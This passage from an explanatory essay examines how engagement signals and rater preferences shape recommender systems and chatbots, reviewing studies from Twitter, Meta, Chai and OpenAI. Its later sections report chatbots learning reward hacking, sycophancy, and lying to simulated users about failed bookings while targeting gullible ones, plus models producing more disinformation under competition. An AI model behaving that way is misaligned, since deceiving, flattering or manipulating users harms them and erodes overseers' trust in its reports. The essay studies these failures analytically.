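In this example, that is 5 steps. If the tempting items were worth 9.5, it would be 20. Users with shorter horizons go along with the system, and their behaviour then confirms that it was right to show them tempting items. (The burden is heaviest where the two kinds of item are close in value, so the user loses less on each item by giving in.)

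A button for showing disinterest can shorten the horizon the user needs. If using it takes 1 unit of effort, and tempting items hold people twice as long as quieter ones, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The user no longer has to refuse every tempting item to show disinterest. Shirali's model makes the user's task easier by assuming that people know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the system has already learned how each type of user behaves.

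Shirali also applies the argument to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer. If long answers are the default because they keep people talking, the engineer has to give something up to change that. The engineer's polite "Yes, go on" will look like agreement.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

These models show how engagement could mislead but don't measure how much it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking relied on predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a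 tweet.

Participants saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. They described the emotions in each one and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Political slant, in either direction | +0.24 |
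| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking algorithm kept people on the site for longer. Yet participants in an audit liked the tweets it chose only slightly better overall than those in a chronological timeline, and they liked its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets. The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

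Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and hostility and made people happier.

Ranking by stated preference reduced hostility, but almost entirely by removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, while tweets from people on that side became rarer. The new timeline was no better than Twitter's ranking in its effect on how participants felt about the two sides. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of these problems, although Twitter's ranking had chosen about half the tweets in the pool.

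This means that surveys, like engagement, can be misleading measures of intellectual value. Someone who says they prefer not to hear from political opponents is reporting their satisfaction accurately, but they may end up knowing less about what those opponents think.

### What the companies have learned

Much of what companies know about inferring value from behaviour comes from internal experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents some of this knowledge, collected at a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, along with public and leaked evidence.

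Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But adding *quality ratings*, scores for an item that don't depend on who is looking at it, often helps in the long run. Facebook removed many of its quality checks for a random group of users, and the largest change came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

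YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and rose within three months. In both cases, an experiment of the usual one or two weeks would have supported the wrong decision. These results show that quality can pay off commercially, but not that users learned more, because the final measure was still activity.

Five of the seven platforms also used *item-level surveys*, which ask a random sample of users about a particular post or video. Companies use the answers to predict how other users would respond, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported that these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful across millions of posts, but they are a weak guide to whether one person valued one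 post.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. People call almost anything "worth your time", so that question doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones. Even so, when Facebook used predicted answers to it in ranking political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding one that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote.

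Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to how Facebook recommends short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asked randomly chosen viewers to rate from one to five how well a video matched their interests, then used predicted ratings to help rank videos. Meta reports that the change showed people more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Social Media Today writes that the match with people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%, but sources differ on the second figure.

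The result suggests that watch time, like clicks in the example of the specialist item, had failed to reflect unusual tastes. The question has limits, though, because someone fascinated by celebrity divorces can truthfully give five out of five to a false rumour about one. An article from the Social Science Research Council describes how academics are also working with Meta to test a version of Facebook's feed that responds to participants' feedback.

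### The case for trusting behaviour

Engagement has serious defenders as a signal of value. Every user supplies it all the time, including the many who never answer a survey or change a setting. It is available for new items within minutes, and it covers people with rare tastes who would hardly appear in a sample. It also takes more effort to give than a survey answer, since watching a two-hour lecture takes two hours and ticking "very informative" takes a moment, and faking that viewing for a million viewers is expensive.

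The strongest argument against ranking stated preferences above behaviour is that it lets a company overrule its users, for example by serving documentaries to someone who says they want them but watches football. Under the two-system model this looks like help, because the model treats System 2 as the real person. But people may state a preference out of vanity or to please the questioner, and relaxing in front of a match is a good use of an evening. People also sometimes predict poorly what they will want, as the unwatched DVD shows.

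The evidence supports part of this defence. People stayed longer with engagement-based feeds over months or years, which would be surprising if the feeds were simply worse. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds had a higher share of posts from untrustworthy sources than the ordinary ranking did, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the ordinary ranking also included quality checks. Even large experiments rarely detect any effect of ranking on broad survey measures of well-being.

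Engagement is fairly easy to exploit, even though it may be hard to fake. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for groups such as African Americans and Christians. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn strong reactions, and the reactions they got from readers were real.

Behaviour also doesn't always reveal a choice. Cunningham and colleagues report, from documents in a court case, that 0.72% of Instagram users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept it hidden when hiding was the default. The company's choice of default largely determined the "preference" that users showed. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had turned off its ranked feed, but the rest hadn't necessarily considered the feed and approved of it.

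The charge of paternalism applies more to quality ratings, where outsiders judge for the user, than to surveys, where users judge for themselves. If a person's choices conflict with their own later opinion, a company that follows the choices is also favouring one over the other. The defence does show that a company shouldn't discard engagement data. The data are most useful for predicting the answers people give on reflection, which are scarcer, and platforms already use the data this way. Cunningham and colleagues also report that effortful actions, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, tend to be more strongly associated with long-term use than quick actions are.

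### When the system writes the items

A recommender system can only choose among things people have already made. Creators learn which posts spread and make more like them, but this takes time, and the system can't insert a cliffhanger into somebody else's lecture. A language model writes its own text, so training can change both the explanation and the devices that keep people reading.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a teaser at the end of an answer raises p, its moreishness, without changing v or q. When only p changes in this way, maximizing engagement leaves the user with no benefit. To do the same, a recommender would have to find an item that was more moreish than the rest but no better or worse, whereas a chatbot can add the same teaser to any answer.

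The companion-app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Users who say farewell have indicated that they are done, so the messages they send afterwards resemble the model's second phase. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to the average number of further messages gives a p of 0.19 after a plain goodbye and 0.78 after the teaser. This calculation treats each message as an item and ignores the possibility that some users reply out of politeness.

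Quality ratings are harder to transfer from recommender systems to chatbots. A news article may have a million readers, so a company can pay experts to rate it, or check whether people who usually disagree with each other all like it. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. A developer can have people rate a sample of answers, but has to rely on a reward model for the rest. Random surveys transfer more easily, because they need only one reader per answer.

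Chatbot developers have a clear advantage over video app companies because their users often type in what they want. A person who opens a video app seldom says what they came for, so the company has to guess their considered (System 2) preferences from clicks. If a chatbot user asks for a two-line summary and then spends 20 minutes in conversation, the developer can compare the session with the original request, though the user may have found something better to talk about.

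A good film leaves people wanting another, but return visits are harder to interpret when the product is an explanation, because a good lesson can remove the need for the next one. A student who finally understands how to factorise equations may stop asking a chatbot for help with them, while a classmate who copies its solutions will return with the next worksheet.

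## What happens when language models are trained on their users' reactions?

Return visits are a poor measure of a lesson's quality, but they are close to the business goal of an app that sells companionship. Chai and Meta, which both have such apps, have published detailed accounts of shaping chatbots with *user signals*, the reactions people give in ordinary use.

### Longer conversations or more return visits

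On the Chai app, people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai made these characters more engaging. The company started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then trained a reward model on users' logs to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

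Choosing among candidates leaves the language model unchanged, which limits how far the score can distort a conversation. If there are four candidates and each has a 2% chance of containing a teaser, at most 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of the replies users see will contain one. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it has no such limit and can make a rare kind of reply typical.

Irvine and colleagues tried three reactions as training data: whether the user wrote again, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars out of four they gave. The stars carried little information, since 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on the length of conversations. A 30-day test compared the other two reactions, with these changes relative to a chatbot that had no reward model:

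| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three training targets, predicting whether users would write again lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest users. Training the model to avoid requests for a different reply, which are complaints about a single message, barely lengthened conversations but increased return visits twice as much. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. A developer who looked only at conversation length would have chosen the worst of the three targets even by the company's own commercial standard, user retention.

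Engagement also depended on things unrelated to the text. Conversations became 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, and 6% shorter when they delayed it by two. They did not measure whether users felt better or learned anything, an omission that matters less for an entertainment app than it would for an assistant that people ask about their medicines.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

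Meta went further and repeatedly retrained the language model behind its social chatbots, which also play characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, the team collected conversations, updated its reward models, used them to train the chatbot, and tested the result on randomly chosen users for seven days.

The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured in two ways. *Breadth* is roughly the share of days in the test on which a person used the chatbot. *Depth* is how much people did, such as how many messages they sent, counting only those who used it at least once. Depth can therefore rise because people leave. If half the users send 20 messages and half send 2, the average is 11, but it rises to 20 if the light users leave. Reporting breadth as well guards against this.

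By Meta's count, seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, although some of the increases could be due to chance. The table shows the last five versions. The *win rate* is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's, on prompts from the public or from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
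|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest public win rate of any version and was the only one to reduce depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, and they limited the win rate to 65% from then on. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but their results put version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1%. Version 11 was also over 65%. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for the others in the table, but any rule based on a single failure is a guess.

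A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 matched annotators' choices in live conversations 61% of the time on that month's data. On batches collected over the next three months, its accuracy was 50% to 51%, which is about chance. Each new version of the language model wrote differently and was used in new conversations, so the team had to keep buying new judgements.

### Why Meta didn't reward thumbs directly

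Those judgements came from trained annotators. Meta also built models to predict whether users would continue, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment, but Nie and colleagues found these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

Users reward the message that completes their task. Someone planning a holiday may need the chatbot to ask about their budget before it suggests anything, but they give a thumbs-up only to the itinerary. A reward model trained on these ratings then favours a long answer over a clarifying question, even when the question made the answer good.

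Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots thank each other and say good night. A thumbs-up isn't tied to particular words, so the reward model learns to score these pleasantries highly. Satisfaction with earlier messages also carries over, so the reward model may give a dull reply a high score because the user was already in a good mood. Finally, the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a reward model can predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone.

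Meta therefore used the predictions for "continue" and "thumbs up" only as extra scores when it selected replies for the chatbot to imitate. The scores have less influence on the chatbot this way, because it copies replies that a model has already written and that have passed other checks, rather than searching for whatever raises the score.

A chatbot can pick up bad habits in training that the reward doesn't encourage. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If they are right, a chatbot could also pick up teasers from conversations that already contain them, even when teasers don't increase the reward.

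Pursuing engagement improved some things that users would probably value for their own sake. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The chatbot also lectured people less and refused fewer harmless requests. Results on standard tests were mixed. Version 14 scored slightly better than the original Llama model on general knowledge (84.5% against 83.6%), but worse on a hard mathematics test (58.7% against 68.0%) and much worse on a test of simple programming (55.8% against 86.0%). Nobody measured what users gained from their conversations with the chatbot.

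Some of the growth had little to do with conversation. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and a version that also offered pictures unasked and included other improvements added another 2.1%. A seven-day test can't show whether people liked the pictures or just the novelty. Facebook and YouTube had already found that experiments of a week or two could lead to the wrong conclusion about quality.

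### Hearts and goodbyes

A separate team at Meta put a user signal directly into reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to a model of users' heart reactions. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' choices, had the same weights in all three. The team tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

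| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only 28 more per 100,000 messages. The fall in helpfulness was in another reward model's score, not in users' reports.

Before this training, the heart model had seemed very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But users often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot trained most strongly on hearts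 began saying goodbye to people who had typed gibberish, and did so again each time they typed more.

The goodbyes accounted for only a small part of the increase in hearts. If they still received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% increase that Han and colleagues observed. Most of the rest probably came from the change of tone, as the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be much of what people want. A cheerful tone is less useful in an answer about tax. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users seldom reward refusals.

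### A failed score or a failed target

Version 12 and the goodbyes both look like reward hacking, but they need different fixes. In version 12, the reward model's score rose while engagement, which it was supposed to predict, did not. A similar gap between score and target appeared when Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against small reward models. Fresh comparisons, a smaller update or a second reward model could all help with that problem.

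In the heart experiment, by contrast, real users sent more hearts. The reward model had predicted their reactions broadly correctly, and even a perfectly accurate one would have favoured cheerfulness and farewells, so the developer has to change what training rewards. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness, so that a goodbye earns credit only when the user is leaving.

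Neither failure is evidence against engagement as such. Version 12 lost some engagement, and the versions trained on hearts learned to close conversations, whereas a teaser is meant to prolong them. Both of those versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Similar faults could appear in a chatbot rewarded for brevity or politeness.

The case against engagement needs an example of people using a chatbot more and getting less from it. Chai and Meta showed that a company can raise use among real people, but they didn't measure what those people gained, so the product may have become better or just harder to stop using. The "one more thing" companion-app experiment comes closer, since most people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

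### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

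OpenAI's later account says the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and brought in fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it calls this an early assessment.

Changes to a model's rewards can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If a developer adds one new reward with a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 on the main one, the frank answer is still ahead by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the developer adds both new rewards with a weight of 0.2 each, the main one has a weight of 0.6, and the flattering answer is ahead by 0.8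 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training favours flattery.

Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the launch process measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and launched the new version. It later called this the wrong decision, and it has since promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when live tests look favourable.

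This failure came more from training the model to win users' approval than from a reward model predicting that approval badly. Users in the live test approved of the update, so a more accurate prediction would also have supported the launch. It is not clear that engagement was part of the problem, since OpenAI reports no increase in time spent or return visits, though its live tests do look at usage.

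It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions contributed. In its first account, from April, OpenAI says it was already using these reactions to teach its models, and that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The May account describes an additional reward, so the update may have increased the use of these reactions rather than introduced it. Neither account reports the effect of removing only the reactions.

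OpenAI said in April that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Measuring satisfaction later helps with flattery that users tire of, or with advice that soon goes wrong. It helps less when the consequences take years to appear. For example, someone whose weak business plan ChatGPT has praised may stay satisfied until the business runs out of money.

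### Advertising and the incentive to hold attention

OpenAI gained a new commercial reason to care about users' attention when it began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and that adverts do not influence them. ChatGPT labels the adverts and shows them separately from its answers. By August, OpenAI had extended them to other countries, including the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

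A chatbot that keeps advertisers out of its answers could still be designed to keep people talking. Stretching a two-message exchange to six would create more room for adverts, even if the chatbot recommended no product. In a separate principle published in January, OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Reece (2026), who quoted it, thought that a company earning money from adverts would find it hard not to seek more of them. That worry about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI trains for. The complaints about teasers, which led to an update in March 2026, came soon after the adverts, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

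### Simulated users who can be fooled

It would be unethical to test on real people whether training makes a chatbot manipulate vulnerable users, so Williams and colleagues had other language models play the users and supply the feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely, and put it into four kinds of conversation. Over several rounds, they trained it directly on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback, using a method that learns from reactions to single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

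In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it claimed that bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of their trips. In the other settings, it encouraged users' harmful wishes, left out the risks of things they were considering, such as smoking, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

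Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users *gameable*, meaning they would give positive feedback to harmful replies. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly, even when only 2% were gameable. It recognised gameable users from background information in the conversation, and the result held when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

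Targeting is simply the best way to collect approval when people differ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that frank replies please 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement to do something harmful pleases 20% and 90%:

| How the chatbot replies | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankly to everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| With encouragement to everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
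| With encouragement to gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A company would see average approval rise by 1.4 points and might conclude that the new version is modestly better. Training on paid annotators' judgments carries less of this risk, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Some of those weaknesses also matter, including a preference for answers that agree with them.

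Two safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The chatbot's scores on safety tests improved, but its harmful behaviour barely declined. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and they showed none at all when 2% of users were gameable.

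### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval from one person at a time. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences in competition with others, and reported how honesty changed along with success:

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in the content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
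| Election campaigns | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The social media result is the clearest case here of engagement itself rising while informational value falls, although the audience was simulated. Disinformation nearly tripled while engagement rose by an amount many companies would welcome, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is relative, however, so it could mean a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58.

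### What simulation can establish

A simulation can show what training will do if users react in a certain way. The booking experiment shows that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to lie when lying gets approval and the user can't check. This behaviour didn't require an unusual training method or a malicious developer, and Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Developers therefore can't assume that earlier safety training will hold.

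These results don't show how often real people would react this way, because Williams and colleagues wrote the conditions under which harmful replies would earn approval. They concede that one of their settings, in which users enjoy a harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn the harmful behaviour. That seems right for a model with millions of users, but real users of this kind might be harder to recognise than simulated ones, and might react less consistently.

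A language model playing a user can also have weaknesses that people don't share. A chatbot trained against it may learn phrases that impress the simulator but not people, or miss tricks that work only on people. The percentages from El and Zou therefore shouldn't serve as forecasts for real shops or elections. The hearts and the GPT-4o update support the general direction of the results, since they show that real users' reactions have patterns a model can exploit, but the faults in those cases were milder than in the simulations.

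### Information that only users have

Users' reactions may still contain useful information. Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results with follow-up messages and described such feedback as hard to use. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was good but the method used to judge it was flawed.

The researchers first planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions. In one example, they removed a condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. A language model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint, and another model checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer.

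| Model that revised the answer | Planted errors fixed, without and with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% → 95.6% | 70% → 89% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% → 77.9% | 26% → 53% |

Language-model judges often failed to pick the revision that resolved the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved it and asked a stronger language model which revision was better. It chose the one made with feedback in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also call a tie, so half isn't quite the chance level. Its choices seem to have favored general improvements in style over the specific correction the user had asked for.

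A further test suggests that this is because language models are worse at recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. Gemini 3 Flash compared revisions by the smaller model, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the user's help. Replacing users with automatic judges would therefore lose information where it is most needed.

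The result for real conversations is weaker than for planted errors. In real conversations, a revision counted as "resolved" if it addressed the user's complaint, even if the complaint was wrong. This measure also favours the model that had read the complaint. A human check agreed well with the automatic verdicts on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The researchers also removed praise and complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as asking afterwards for a pasta recipe to be made vegan. Just under half of the feedback remained. The experiments revised individual answers, which is easier than training a model on the corrections.

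Still, written corrections can give developers information that thumbs and hearts don't. "This would delete every account" identifies the fault, and someone else can check it. Users might give a thumbs-down to a dangerous command, a slow reply or an unwelcome truth, and the rating alone doesn't show which. A developer could use reactions to find answers worth inspecting and corrections to find out what was wrong with them, without using either as the score to maximise. This depends on users noticing the problem, and they may not notice that a command is destructive until they have run it.

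## Can raters' preferences tell an informative answer from an appealing one?

Users who leave hearts and thumbs don't give reasons, and they may be enjoying the conversation or hurrying to end it. Paid raters seem more dependable because a developer can tell them to reward information and ignore charm, but their choices can still mix up the two. One cause is *confounding*, which happens when the informative answers in the data are also the appealing ones, so nobody can tell which quality raters chose them for. Better-designed comparisons can fix this, but they can't change raters' tastes if raters simply like appealing answers better.

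### Qualities that arrive together

Suppose raters care only about information, and the more informative answer in every pair is also more appealing by the same amount, perhaps because people who know a subject well tend to write well about it. A reward model fits one weight for information and another for appeal. With both qualities measured in made-up units, an answer that is ahead by 1 on each wins 73% of the time, and any two weights that add up to 1 predict this perfectly.

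The choice of weights starts to matter when the language model writes answers unlike those in the data. Take a plain answer with 2 units of information and no appeal, and a vivid one with 0.5 units of information and 2 of appeal:

| Weight on information | Weight on appeal | Fit to the existing data | Predicted wins for the vivid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Perfect | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Perfect | 56% |
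| 0 | 1 | Perfect | 88% |

The raters in this example would choose the vivid answer 18% of the time, but a million more pairs of the same kind would fit all three rows equally well. Developers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. The usual form of this penalty would favour the even split in the middle row, and training would then push the language model towards the vivid answer.

The standard test of a reward model won't detect this, because the held-out comparisons developers use come from the same source as the training comparisons and have the same correlation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that does well on such a test but produces poor behaviour when a system optimises it.

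Two qualities of an answer are rarely perfectly correlated, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that separating their effects takes much more data when the correlation is strong. In ordinary linear regression, the data needed for a given precision grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two qualities. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires about 5 times as much data as no correlation, and 0.99 requires about 50 times as much.

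Varying the qualities on purpose costs much less, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend it. A developer can write up the same facts in a plain version and a vivid one. Raters who care only about information will split evenly between the two. If they value appeal as much as information, a gap of 2 units in appeal will lead them to choose the vivid version 88% of the time. A few hundred such pairs would be enough to tell these two cases apart.

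Differences between people can also confound the data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them because the detail suits their work. If the people who write the questions also rate the answers, a reward model may learn that jargon is good for everyone. Assigning questions to raters at random breaks the link between topic and rater, but raters then judge answers to questions they didn't want answered.

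### A real taste for the hook

Now suppose that raters value both qualities equally:

score = information + appeal

The plain answer scores 2 and the vivid one 2.5. By the usual formula, the vivid answer wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, of comparisons.

The two qualities aren't confounded this time, because the raters have seen every combination of them, and the reward model has correctly learned a weight of 1 for each. More data of the same kind will only make those estimates more exact, and pooling several raters' judgements strengthens the preference for the vivid answer. If five raters vote on each pair and the majority decides, the vivid answer wins 72% of the time.

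A developer who wants informative answers can delete the appeal term from the fitted formula. The vivid answer then scores 0.5 against the other answer's 2, and its share falls to 18%. The developer of a comedy app could instead delete the information term, which would give the vivid answer 88%. Nothing in the comparisons supports deleting one term rather than the other, so developers have to choose based on what they think answers are for.

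Appeal sometimes helps information reach the reader, so feedback that ignores appeal can favour the answer that teaches less. For example, a plain answer might contain 2 units of information, spread evenly, and a vivid one only 0.5. If readers abandon the plain answer a fifth of the way through but finish the vivid one, they take in 0.4 units from the plain answer and 0.5 from the vivid one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, and flexible enough to match them exactly, still favours agreement with a user's false belief whenever raters do on average.

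The reward depends on an answer's average log-odds of winning, not on its share of the votes. For example, suppose one answer endorses a false belief and ten others correct it. Raters prefer the endorsement to each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but to the one excellent correction only 1% of the time. The endorsement wins 54% of all the comparisons, yet its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A developer may therefore gain more from a few excellent corrections than from many adequate ones.

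### Agreement and fluff in real comparisons

The best-known evidence on flattery comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A formula using only these labels predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

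Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, from 2023, on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction was a line like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", with no explanation, so the comparison doesn't separate agreement from detail. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsements, although on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were also unusually good, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

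Paid raters in the same study mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the people who held the mistaken belief. Someone who did hold it might be harder to persuade. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that raters are more biased when they judge answers to their own questions.

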